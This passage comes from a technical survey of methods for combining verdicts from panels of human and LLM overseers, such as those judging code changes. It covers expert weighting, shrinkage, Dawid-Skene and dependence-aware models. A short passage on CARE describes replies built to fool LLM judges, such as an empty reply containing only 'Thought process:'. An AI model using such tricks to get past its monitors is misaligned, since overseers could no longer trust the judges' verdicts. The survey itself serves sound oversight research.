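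The expert in the second row may simply have given very wide ranges, so the information score is higher for narrow ones. For each question, the score is the sum of pₖ × log(pₖ/rₖ), where rₖ is the share of the plausible range that bin k takes up. The expert's overall score is the average over all questions. If the plausible range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores 0, and one who answers 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76.

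An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score

unless the calibration score is below a cut-off, in which case the weight is zero. The model then uses the weights in a linear pool. To set the cut-off, the analyst tries different values and keeps the one at which the pool itself, scored as if it were another expert, does best on the seed questions.

Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. Calibration scores are also usually low. When Calleo recalculated 45 published studies, 75% of the 453 experts scored below 0.05. In a study of political violence, all 15 experts who had answered every seed question scored below 0.001, yet one of them received 98.2% of the weight because the others had done even worse. An expert with a large weight has therefore outscored the rest of the panel, but may still be poorly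 calibrated.

A, B and C give probabilities for a yes-or-no question instead of estimating a quantity. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, describes how the classical model handles such questions. Experts assign each event to a probability band, such as 10% to 20%, and the analyst can then compare each band with how often its events happened.

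### Performance weights or equal weights

Researchers have tested the model on dozens of real panels, though Cooke coauthored the main evaluations. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance-weighted pools with equally weighted pools in 33 professional studies, scoring each pool by the product of its calibration and information. The performance-weighted pools scored higher in 32 of the studies.

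That comparison set and tested the weights on the same seed questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to an earlier comparison of the same kind, in which performance weights won 44 times out of 45, because the weights may not carry over to new questions and because scoring the pools with the model's own formula may favor the model.

Cross-validation deals with the first objection. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. But the typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.36 to 1.44. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) updated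 the tally to 42 of 49 studies.

The second objection still has some force. On new questions, the pools with performance weights were less well calibrated than those with equal weights, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared with 0.54. They scored better overall because their ranges were narrower. Narrower ranges may be worth some loss of calibration to somebody planning for a volcanic eruption, but the result is weak evidence about whether a weighted panel would give more accurate yes-or-no verdicts.

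Performance weights also improved point estimates, which are closer to what a code-review panel needs. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used the average of the experts' middle estimates as a baseline. Pooling the experts' full distributions and taking the middle of the result improved on that baseline by 46% with equal weights and by 65% with performance weights.

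Other tests had more mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, and performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke argue that this method is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. The coin has landed heads and tails equally often, so both experts get equal weight and the pool gives heads 50%. If the test leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pool gives heads 68% and the missing tail only 32%. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the pool predicts every omitted toss badly.

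Hanea and colleagues report a more basic argument against performance weights, that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a similar point by Bolger and Rowe, that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem equal weights avoid. Equal weights also need no seed questions and give the experts nothing to dispute.

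Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts might be due only to luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each simulated expert had a random mix of the panel's answers. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of 49 studies, the experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. This is good evidence that the differences are real, but it doesn't show that ten seed questions are enough to measure them.

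### How little twenty cases can tell

Suppose an overseer was right in 16 out of 20 test cases. The obvious estimate of their accuracy is 80%, which gives a log-odds weight of 1.39. But a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 58% to 92%, so the right weight could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.4. An overseer at the low end should have very little influence, while one at the high end should outvote five overseers who are each right 60% of the time.

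With 160 right out of 200, the interval narrows to 74% to 85%, and the weight to 1.0 to 1.7. If two overseers with true rates of 80% and 70% judge separate sets of cases, each must judge nearly 300 for the panel to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Recalibration has the same problem in a worse form, because each band holds only part of the record. If A's 65% comes from 13 out of 20 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 82%, and the probability of a flaw in the running example anywhere from 25% to 67%. Even 130 out of 200 cases wouldn't quite rule out the break-even rate of 69%.

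The weights in Cooke's model can change greatly with small changes in the seed questions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways of choosing 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Depending on which three questions were left out, the same expert's judgment could be ignored or be the only one counted.

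Related test cases give a panel even less information than their number suggests. Seed questions often cover the same quantity in several regions or years, so one unexpected event can make an expert wrong about many of them together. In three studies with such questions, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimate depends on how one models the connections. In simulations with strongly related questions, the usual formula scored as many as 68% of perfectly calibrated experts below 0.05, when it should have scored only 5% that low. Twenty test changes from one part of a codebase could mislead a panel in the same way.

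### Shrinking the weights

A compromise between trusting a short record and ignoring it is shrinkage, which pulls each overseer's success rate towards the panel's average. If an overseer was right in c of n cases, the adjusted rate is

(c + m × panel average) / (n + m)

This amounts to adding m imaginary cases in which the overseer performed as well as the panel average. Suppose m is 20 and three overseers judged 20 cases each, getting 16, 12 and 12 right, for a panel average of 67%.

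| Record | Raw success rate | Raw weight | Adjusted rate | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 1.39 | 73% | 1.01 |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 0.41 | 63% | 0.55 |
| No record yet | – | – | 67% | 0.69 |

The first overseer outvotes the other two by 1.39 to 0.81 with the raw weights, but loses to them by 1.09 to 1.01 with the adjusted weights. A difference of four cases out of 20 isn't enough to let one overseer overrule two. As the record grows, the imaginary cases matter less and the adjusted weights move towards the raw ones.

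The right m depends on how much the true success rates of overseers on a panel differ. An m of 20 fits a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, m should be nearly 90, and the weights would stay close to equal for a long time.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses a simpler formula for LLM judges:

weight = log((c + 1) / (n − c + 1))

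This pulls weights towards zero instead of towards equality. A judge with two right answers out of two gets a weight of 1.10, where the raw formula would give an infinite one. A judge with no record gets a weight of zero, which makes sense for an unknown model but less sense for a newly hired engineer, who is probably about as good as the others.

Rough weights are often good enough. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) considers five independent reviewers, three of whom are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. The ideal weights let the best reviewer decide every case, so the panel is right 90% of the time. The paper then lets someone who is right only 60% of the time set the weights by estimating how often each reviewer would agree with them. These weights are much too small and too close together, but the panel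 is still right 89.8% of the time, because the best reviewer is outvoted only when all four others disagree. The most important things are to rank the reviewers in roughly the right order and to spot any who are usually wrong.

A hard cut-off does the opposite of shrinkage, and Calleo's simulations suggest that it can make the pool less accurate. Each simulated panel had eight experts and 20 seed questions. With the optimized cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the pool's error on new questions ranged from 6% lower to 1% higher than with equal weights. Without the cut-off, the error was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights. In Colson and Cooke's tests on the original seed questions, the cut-off had looked like a clear improvement.

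### Weights for LLM judges

A developer can cheaply run an LLM judge on hundreds of cases with known answers, so the judge's record can be much longer than a human expert's. With a record that long, dropping weak judges can work well. Li used half of the cases in two datasets to set the weights and the other half to test them.

| Rule | JudgeBench, 38 judges | RewardBench, 104 judges |
|---|---|---|
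| Majority vote | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| Log-odds weights, all judges | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Log-odds weights, best ten | 78.5% | 95.8% |
| Log-odds weights, best three | 80.3% | 95.7% |

Weak judges should do no harm if the panel knows every judge's accuracy exactly and their errors are independent. Li shows that under these conditions, a judge who is right 30% of the time is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, because the panel can reverse the weaker judge's vote. But real judges share errors, so dozens of mediocre ones can outvote a few good ones while repeating the same mistake. This is probably why the best three did so much better on JudgeBench. JudgeBench also had about 175 known answers to identify them with, many more than the 20 seed questions in Calleo's simulations.

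More complicated weights may need more answers than a panel has. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared simple weights with a table that lists a separate success rate for every combination of verdicts. Such a table can capture patterns that weights miss, for instance that two judges are reliable only when they disagree with a third. But seven judges with two possible verdicts produce 128 combinations, many of which will rarely or never occur in the test cases. Across four datasets and various numbers of human labels, the simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, 11 of them statistically clear. The table did better on artificial data with a strong six-way pattern and enough labels to learn it.

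Kohli had the same difficulty with weights designed to cancel the correlations among nine judges. They gave the highest accuracy of any method on RewardBench (94.1%) and MNLI (72.4%), but their accuracy on AlphaNLI (86.2%) was lower than a majority vote's. Kohli suspects that the weights fitted accidental patterns in the correlations.

*AGORA* (2026) combines LLM judges' ratings using weights learned from small evaluation sets. Shrinking the weights slightly improved the rank correlation with human ratings on one dataset of conversations, from 0.697 to 0.705. When the researchers added two adversarial judges to the panel, shrinkage helped more, raising the correlation from 0.663 to 0.680.

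Separate cases should be used to choose the judges, fit their weights and check the result, because a panel nearly always performs better on the cases used to build it than on new ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a quarter of the cases with known answers to rank the judges, half to fit the weights and a quarter to choose among the resulting panels.

### Rescaling confidence in votes among models

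Some systems rescale confidence without any track record. An early example is ReConcile, in which three models (ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2) discussed a question for up to three rounds and then voted. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, noticed that the models nearly always stated high confidence, so their votes had nearly equal weight. They replaced the stated numbers with these:

| Stated confidence | Weight of the vote |
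|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.8 |
| 80% to 89% | 0.5 |
| Above 60%, below 80% | 0.3 |
| 60% or less | 0.1 |

In the running example, A would have a weight of 0.8 and B and C would have 0.1 each, so the panel would call the change flawed, whereas adding up the raw confidences gave the opposite verdict. The new scale is steep, like log-odds, so a confident vote counts several times as much as a hesitant one.

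On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the rescaled vote was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote and 74.7% for the most confident model. Most of the small gain over a majority vote came from using confidence at all, rather than from rescaling it. In another comparison, a majority vote was right 76% of the time, a vote with the raw confidences 78% and the rescaled vote 79%. That test used 100 questions, so rescaling added about one correct answer. The researchers also picked the scale after comparing several on such tasks, which would make it look a little better than it is. Most of ReConcile's advantage over earlier systems probably came from using different model families, which Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, names as the main source of its improvement.

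Later results are no more dramatic. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from a small OpenAI model and weighted them by stated confidence. This beat a majority vote, and a confidence scale from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. They present the result as an illustration and recommend testing the method on the task at hand before using it. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the one model that lost accuracy from confidence weighting gave only a few distinct confidence values. A fixed scale can't correct that, and finding out whether a model is right 95% or 60% of the time when it gives 90% confidence requires a record of its performance on questions with known answers.

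### When a good record misleads

A track record is useful only if the test cases resemble the real ones. Test sets often contain far more flawed changes than ordinary work does, so confidences recalibrated on them overstate the chance of a flaw in ordinary work. Suppose half of the test cases were flawed but only 10% of real changes are. We would then multiply the panel's odds of 0.83 in the running example by 1/9, which lowers the probability of a flaw from 45% to 8%. Test cases may also be easier than real ones, since an old bug can enter the test set only if somebody found it.

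Skill also varies by topic. Zhu and colleagues let the data decide how many of their seven judges to use, and the number averaged 4.5 for safety questions, 2.2 for mathematics and 2.6 for code. A panel can keep a separate record for each topic, but 100 test cases spread over five topics leave only 20 for each, so each topic's success rate is uncertain. It makes sense to shrink these rates towards the overseer's overall rate.

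Overseers may also behave differently if they can tell which cases are tests. A reviewer who recognizes a planted bug may look harder at that change than at real ones. A panel can guard against this by hiding the test cases among the real ones, as METR did with its human-written code changes. It can also score overseers on their real verdicts once the outcomes are known. But a blocked change never runs, so nobody finds out whether it would have failed. Unless the panel investigates some of the changes it blocks, false alarms may never lower an overseer's score.

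Finally, a model's track record applies only to one version of the model with one set of instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that altering the prompt changed about a third of the verdicts of four small judge models, and a new version of a model could easily change as many. A replacement model therefore needs a new record. It can build one in an afternoon by working through all the old test cases, which no human reviewer could do. But if the test cases are public, the new version may have seen the answers in training, so some should stay private.

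## Estimating reliability when the right answers are unknown

A panel can keep a track record only if someone eventually finds out which verdicts were right. Companies that buy labels through crowdsourcing, in which many people online do small tasks for pay, often never find out. Hundreds of workers may label thousands of images or comments, with only a few labels for each item. The companies can still use the pattern of agreement among workers to estimate who is reliable.

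Suppose A, B and C judge the same thousand code changes, err independently, and are each as accurate on flawed changes as on acceptable ones. Two overseers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, they agree at the rate pq + (1−p)(1−q), which can be rearranged as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the changes, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third cancels everything that depends on B and C:

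(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

Here p is A's accuracy. Since 2p − 1 is 0.8, A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, even though nobody knows the right answer for any of the changes.

However, 2p − 1 could also be −0.8. If the three overseers had accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, they would agree exactly as often as if their accuracies were 90%, 80% and 70%. Choosing between these solutions requires assuming that the overseers are better than chance on the whole.

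### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method, meant for cases in which several doctors examine the same patients. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), which presents a quicker variant, notes that many researchers still use the original as a baseline. It estimates an error table for each overseer, showing how often they give each verdict for each true answer. For yes-or-no verdicts, the table consists of the overseer's sensitivity and specificity. The algorithm has four steps:

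1. Treat the majority verdict on each item as the right answer for now.
2. Estimate the base rate and each overseer's error table from these provisional answers.
3. Use the base rate and the tables to recalculate the probability that each item is flawed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they hardly change.

Here is one round with three overseers and five code changes.

| Change | A | B | C | Majority | Probability of a flaw after one round |
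|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed | 93% |
| 2 | Flawed | Flawed | Acceptable | Flawed | 90% |
| 3 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | 15% |
| 4 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Flawed | Acceptable | 20% |
| 5 | Flawed | Acceptable | Flawed | Flawed | 75% |

The majority judged changes 1, 2 and 5 to be flawed. A flagged all three, while B and C flagged two each. A and B passed both acceptable changes, and C passed one. No overseer is perfect, so we add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each count. A's sensitivity, for example, becomes 4/5 instead of 3/3.

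| Overseer | Sensitivity | Specificity | "Flawed" multiplies the odds by | "Acceptable" multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 3.2 | 0.27 |
| B | 60% | 75% | 2.4 | 0.53 |
| C | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.80 |

The multipliers are the likelihood ratios from the section on stated confidence. For a verdict of "flawed", the ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and for "acceptable" it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Three of the five changes are provisionally flawed, so the odds start at 1.5. For change 5, they become

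1.5 × 3.2 × 0.53 × 1.2 = 3.07

which is a probability of 75%. Changes 2 and 5 both have two votes for "flawed", but the algorithm is surer about change 2, where the dissenter is C. In the next round, change 5 counts as three quarters of a flawed change and one quarter of an acceptable one, so B's failure to flag it counts as only three quarters of a miss.

If the next change divides the panel as in the running example, with A against B and C, these tables give odds of 2.05 and a 67% probability of a flaw. A's judgment would outweigh the other two even though nobody stated a confidence. Five changes are far too few to justify giving A so much weight, but a panel that has judged thousands could rely on its tables much more, provided the method's assumptions hold.

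When records are short, it may help to estimate only one accuracy for each overseer instead of separate sensitivity and specificity. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls these the one-coin and two-coin models. Estimation can also start from random error tables instead of majority labels, as in a version given in *SkillAggregation* (2024), where every entry is between 50% and 100%.

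### How shared errors look like expertise

Dawid-Skene assumes that errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are copies of the same model that is right 60% of the time. B and C always agree with each other, and each agrees with A on 58% of changes. The formula at the start of this section then gives estimated accuracies of 100% for B and C and 58% for A.

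Dawid-Skene makes the same mistake. B and C always form the majority, so the first round estimates that they make no errors, and later rounds leave that estimate unchanged. The panel therefore follows B and C every time and is right 60% of the time, while A alone would have been right 90%.

B and C don't have to be exact copies. If their errors correlate at 0.39, the average among Kohli's nine judges, they agree on 71% of changes. The formula then puts B and C at 82% and A at 62%, so A, the best overseer, still looks like the worst. A few test cases with known answers can expose the problem, because an overseer who is really right 60% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of getting ten out of ten.

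Kohli found that Dawid-Skene did no better than majority vote on most datasets, but other results vary widely. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 16 panels of four language models on each of three datasets. Dawid-Skene was more accurate in 46 of the 48 comparisons, usually by less than three percentage points. By contrast, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used panels of 11 to 20 small models. On two datasets where the models picked the better or the safer of two AI replies, Dawid-Skene was right about 55% of the time, compared with 70% for majority vote.

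For human workers, the gains are often small. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that majority vote beat most of these methods on many real crowdsourced datasets, and that the best earlier method beat majority vote only narrowly. Companies usually screen their workers and buy several labels for each item, which leaves fewer errors for these methods to correct.

The method also fails when most overseers are wrong. *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* (Baba, 2018) explains that such algorithms treat workers who side with the majority as reliable, and therefore reinforce the majority's errors on questions that need specialist knowledge. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) argues that LLM judges rarely behave adversarially and differ mainly in how well they notice small differences in quality.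 But LLM judges can do worse than chance on difficult cases, as Mistral Nemo did on JudgeBench.

Baba describes a way to find a few experts in a large crowd by voting on whole sets of answers. Suppose two experts know the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and eight other people guess. A majority vote on each question separately is right only about 75% of the time. But there are 1,024 ways to answer all ten questions, so two guessers will rarely give the same set of answers, while the experts always will. The most common set is therefore probably the experts'. However, LLM judges that share a misconception would give the same wrong answers, and the method would wrongly identify them as the experts.

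### Adding workers' confidence

Workers can also say how sure they are, but some are overconfident and others underconfident. *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores* (Oyama, Baba and colleagues, 2013) therefore extends Dawid-Skene to learn how to interpret each worker's stated confidence. Besides the error table, the algorithm estimates how often a worker reports high confidence for each combination of the true answer and the label the worker gave.

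Suppose A is highly confident in 80% of correct "flawed" verdicts and 40% of false ones. High confidence then doubles the evidence factor for A's "flawed" verdict above, from 3.2 to 6.4. Low confidence accompanies 20% of the correct verdicts and 60% of the false ones, so it cuts the factor to about 1.07, and a hesitant objection from A would hardly count. If A were equally confident in right and wrong verdicts, the algorithm would learn to ignore A's confidence.

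Oyama and colleagues asked 100 workers to identify the birds in ten pictures, with two possible names for each, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They counted a rating as high or low relative to that worker's own median, to remove differences in how people use the scale. The correlation between workers' average confidence and their accuracy was 0.455.

With five or ten workers per picture, both versions of the new method beat majority vote and plain Dawid-Skene. The version with a separate confidence table for each worker did best with five workers. With 50 workers, majority vote was just as accurate. In another test of 120 general-knowledge questions, with about five answers each, a single shared table worked better than individual ones. Oyama and colleagues suggest that these workers differed less in confidence. Individual tables also require estimating more numbers from the same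 few answers. The first test used only ten pictures, but the results suggest that confidence is most useful when a panel is small, as most panels of overseers are.

*Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (2017) reached the opposite conclusion. In its model, the best weights are the same whether or not workers report confidence, and sorting confidence into a few levels adds noise that can make the result worse. But workers in this model can skip questions, unlike overseers who must give a verdict on every change. If workers skip the questions they are unsure about, they have already removed many of the answers they would have marked as low-confidence.

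### The surprisingly popular answer

Weighting votes by confidence doesn't always correct a mistaken majority. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large and famous city. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, but they were only about as confident as the majority, so weighting by confidence didn't change the result.

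Prelec and colleagues also asked each person to predict how many others would say yes. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered because they knew about the common mistake. The average predicted share of yes votes was therefore higher than the actual share. The rule is to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted, which here is "no".

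Prelec and colleagues modeled this question and another, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is), to show why votes and confidence aren't enough. In their model, people reason perfectly from what they know.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
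| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidences but different right answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidences can get both right. The questions differ in the prior that everybody shares before getting private evidence, which is 58% for yes in the Philadelphia question and 33% in the Columbia question. If the panel knew this prior, it could divide out the extra copies as it does with a base rate, and the predictions help when the panel doesn't know it.

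Estimates of art prices show how a shared prior can distort a vote. Professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of 90 artworks, and both groups leaned towards low prices, which is reasonable for an unfamiliar work because most art is cheap. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

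Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 questions for which people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

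The gain was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On most general-knowledge questions, the average prediction was close to an even split, where the rule gives nearly the same answer as a majority vote. State capitals suit the rule unusually well because people who know the right answer often also know the popular mistake.

Unlike Dawid-Skene, the rule works on a single question, so a panel could use it on its first case. Suppose B and C expect 10% of reviewers to call the code change flawed, while A, who has found a subtle bug, expects 20%. The average prediction is 13%, but one in three overseers objects, so "flawed" is surprisingly popular. The theoretical guarantee, however, is for large groups. On a panel of three, a single objection is always 33% of the votes, so even a careless one decides the case whenever the average prediction is lower than that.

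An overseer could also manipulate the result by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people for accurate predictions to discourage this.

### Second-order information from LLM judges

A developer can run LLM judges on thousands of cases and calculate how well each judge's answer predicts the others' answers, instead of asking for predictions. Ai and colleagues call this second-order information, while the judges' accuracies are first-order information. If the accuracies are known and errors are independent, the best weight for a judge with accuracy x on questions with K possible answers is

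w = log((K − 1) × x / (1 − x))

With two possible answers, this is the usual log-odds weight. With four, a judge who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 1.50 instead of 0.41, because chance accuracy is 25% and wrong votes are split among three answers.

When the accuracies are unknown, Ai and colleagues estimate them in two ways. OW-L finds the accuracies that best fit how often each pair of judges agrees, as in the calculation at the start of this section. Like one round of Dawid-Skene, OW-I chooses provisional answers and counts how often each judge matches them, but it chooses those answers with a new rule, inverse surprising popularity (ISP).

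Ai and colleagues illustrate ISP with four judges answering a yes-or-no question, two of whom are always right and two of whom guess. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. The accurate judges predict each other's votes perfectly, so their agreement is unsurprising, and the surprisingly popular rule picks the guessers' answer. ISP compares the votes for each answer with the number expected if every judge had voted the other way. The right answer got two votes and the expected number was 1.67, so ISP picks it. In this example, majority vote is right 87.5% of the time, the surprisingly popular rule 75% and ISP 100%.

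The main experiment used GPT-4o and three smaller models, all several generations old. The UltraFeedback task is to pick the better of two AI replies, MMLU consists of exam questions with four options, and the ARMMAN task is to predict whether a mother in India will listen to the next message from a health program.

| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
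| Dawid-Skene | 73.1% | 90.1% | 85.5% |
| ISP | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| OW-L | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority vote are small but very unlikely to be luck, since the datasets contain between about 12,000 and 110,000 questions. Dawid-Skene already provides roughly half to three quarters of the improvement. On MMLU, the best single model is still better than every panel, although without known answers you couldn't be sure which model that is.

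Gains were much larger when panels included weak models. On ARMMAN, a panel of GPT-4o and three weaker models was right 78.1% of the time by majority vote and 85.3% with OW-L. The best single model in the table also scored 85.3%, so GPT-4o probably had enough weight to decide every case. If so, OW-L found one good judge without known answers, which is useful but different from combining several good ones.

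Ai and colleagues prove that the right answer's average lead is larger under ISP than under majority vote, and smaller under the surprisingly popular rule. But a larger average lead doesn't guarantee more correct verdicts. The surprisingly popular rule beat majority vote for 15 of the 16 panels on UltraFeedback, although it lost for all 16 on MMLU.

The proofs assume that errors are independent or depend only on the question's difficulty. The methods still beat majority vote when Ai and colleagues put several models from the same family on a panel, but they have limited ability to correct errors that most judges share. On the MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, majority vote was right 17.2% of the time and OW-L 24.8%.

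### Modeling what the judges share

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, include the dependence between judges in the model. Ising models come from physics, where they describe how neighboring magnets influence one another. Here they describe how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. The resulting rule is

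log-odds of a flaw = constant + a weight for each judge who votes "flawed" + a weight for each pair who both do

If B and C tend to raise the same false alarms but catch different flaws, their pair gets a negative weight, which offsets some of the evidence from their two votes. If judges' votes are as strongly correlated on flawed items as on acceptable ones, the pair weights are zero and the rule is an ordinary weighted vote, with individual weights estimated in a way that allows for the dependence.

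Agreement can be evidence against the verdict that judges agree on. Suppose a large panel always gives mixed verdicts on acceptable changes but votes almost unanimously on flawed ones, usually for "flawed" and sometimes for "acceptable". Near-unanimous approval then suggests a flaw. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in such a case, a rule that treats the judges as independent keeps making errors however many judges join, even if each judge is better than chance, while a rule that uses the dependence between judges makes almost none.

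They tested the models with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same dependence for both answers | Ising, separate dependence for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

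These are large gains, but the comparison leaves out the best single judge, which was often hard to beat in other experiments. The most flexible model also needs a lot of data, because with six judges it has 43 parameters to estimate, compared with 13 for Dawid-Skene. The results in the table used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled items, and 50 reviewed code changes would be too few to fit the model reliably.

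Zhao and colleagues look for the causes of shared errors instead of estimating every pair separately. In their model, a judge's score depends on the quality of the output, on confounders such as its length or style, and on noise. Their method, CARE, uses the correlations among the judges' scores to separate these influences and estimate quality. CARE-SVD is for continuous scores, while CARE-Tensor treats quality as binary and needs groups of judges that are independent of each other once the shared influences are accounted for.

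| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on all six datasets, but CARE-SVD did worse than majority vote on three. On six other datasets, where judges gave numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had the smallest average error on all of them. Its largest reduction in error relative to majority vote was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback, though a plain average of the ratings achieved most of that reduction.

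CARE also helped against replies designed to fool judges. Some judges accept a reply that contains no answer, only a phrase such as "Thought process:". Majority vote marked that reply as correct 67% of the time, and CARE-Tensor never did. But CARE-Tensor still accepted some other empty replies 37% to 50% of the time.

The difficult step is deciding which of the shared influences is quality. CARE-SVD normally assumes that quality is the strongest. If all the judges reward length more consistently than correctness, the method could label length as quality and correctness as the confounder. Agreement among the judges can't rule this out, so Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human-rated examples when the assumption is in doubt.

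## Strict and lenient scorers in peer review

Dawid-Skene and its successors assume that every case has a right answer, even if nobody knows it, but overseers also judge some work that has no right answer. Whether a research paper deserves a place at a conference, or whether working code is clean enough to keep, depends partly on what the reader values. Overseers usually score such work on a scale, for instance from 1 to 10, and no later test settles who was right.

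Scientific conferences face this problem on a large scale. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received 1,678 papers in 2014 and gave each at least three reviewers. Some reviewers are stricter than others, so a paper's chances of acceptance depend partly on who reviews it.

### Subtracting leniency

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe how they corrected for this as chairs of the 2014 conference. Their model splits each score into three parts:

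score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + remainder

Quality is the part of a review score that all reviewers of a paper share. Leniency is how much higher or lower a reviewer scores papers in general. The rest is what the reviewer thinks of that particular paper.

Suppose reviewers A and C have scored the same three papers. A gave them 4, 5 and 6, and C gave them 7, 6 and 8, which is two points higher on average. A then gives paper X a 6, and C gives paper Y a 7. Y is ahead on the raw scores. If we correct for the two-point difference by adding a point to A's score and subtracting one from C's, X leads by 7 to 6.

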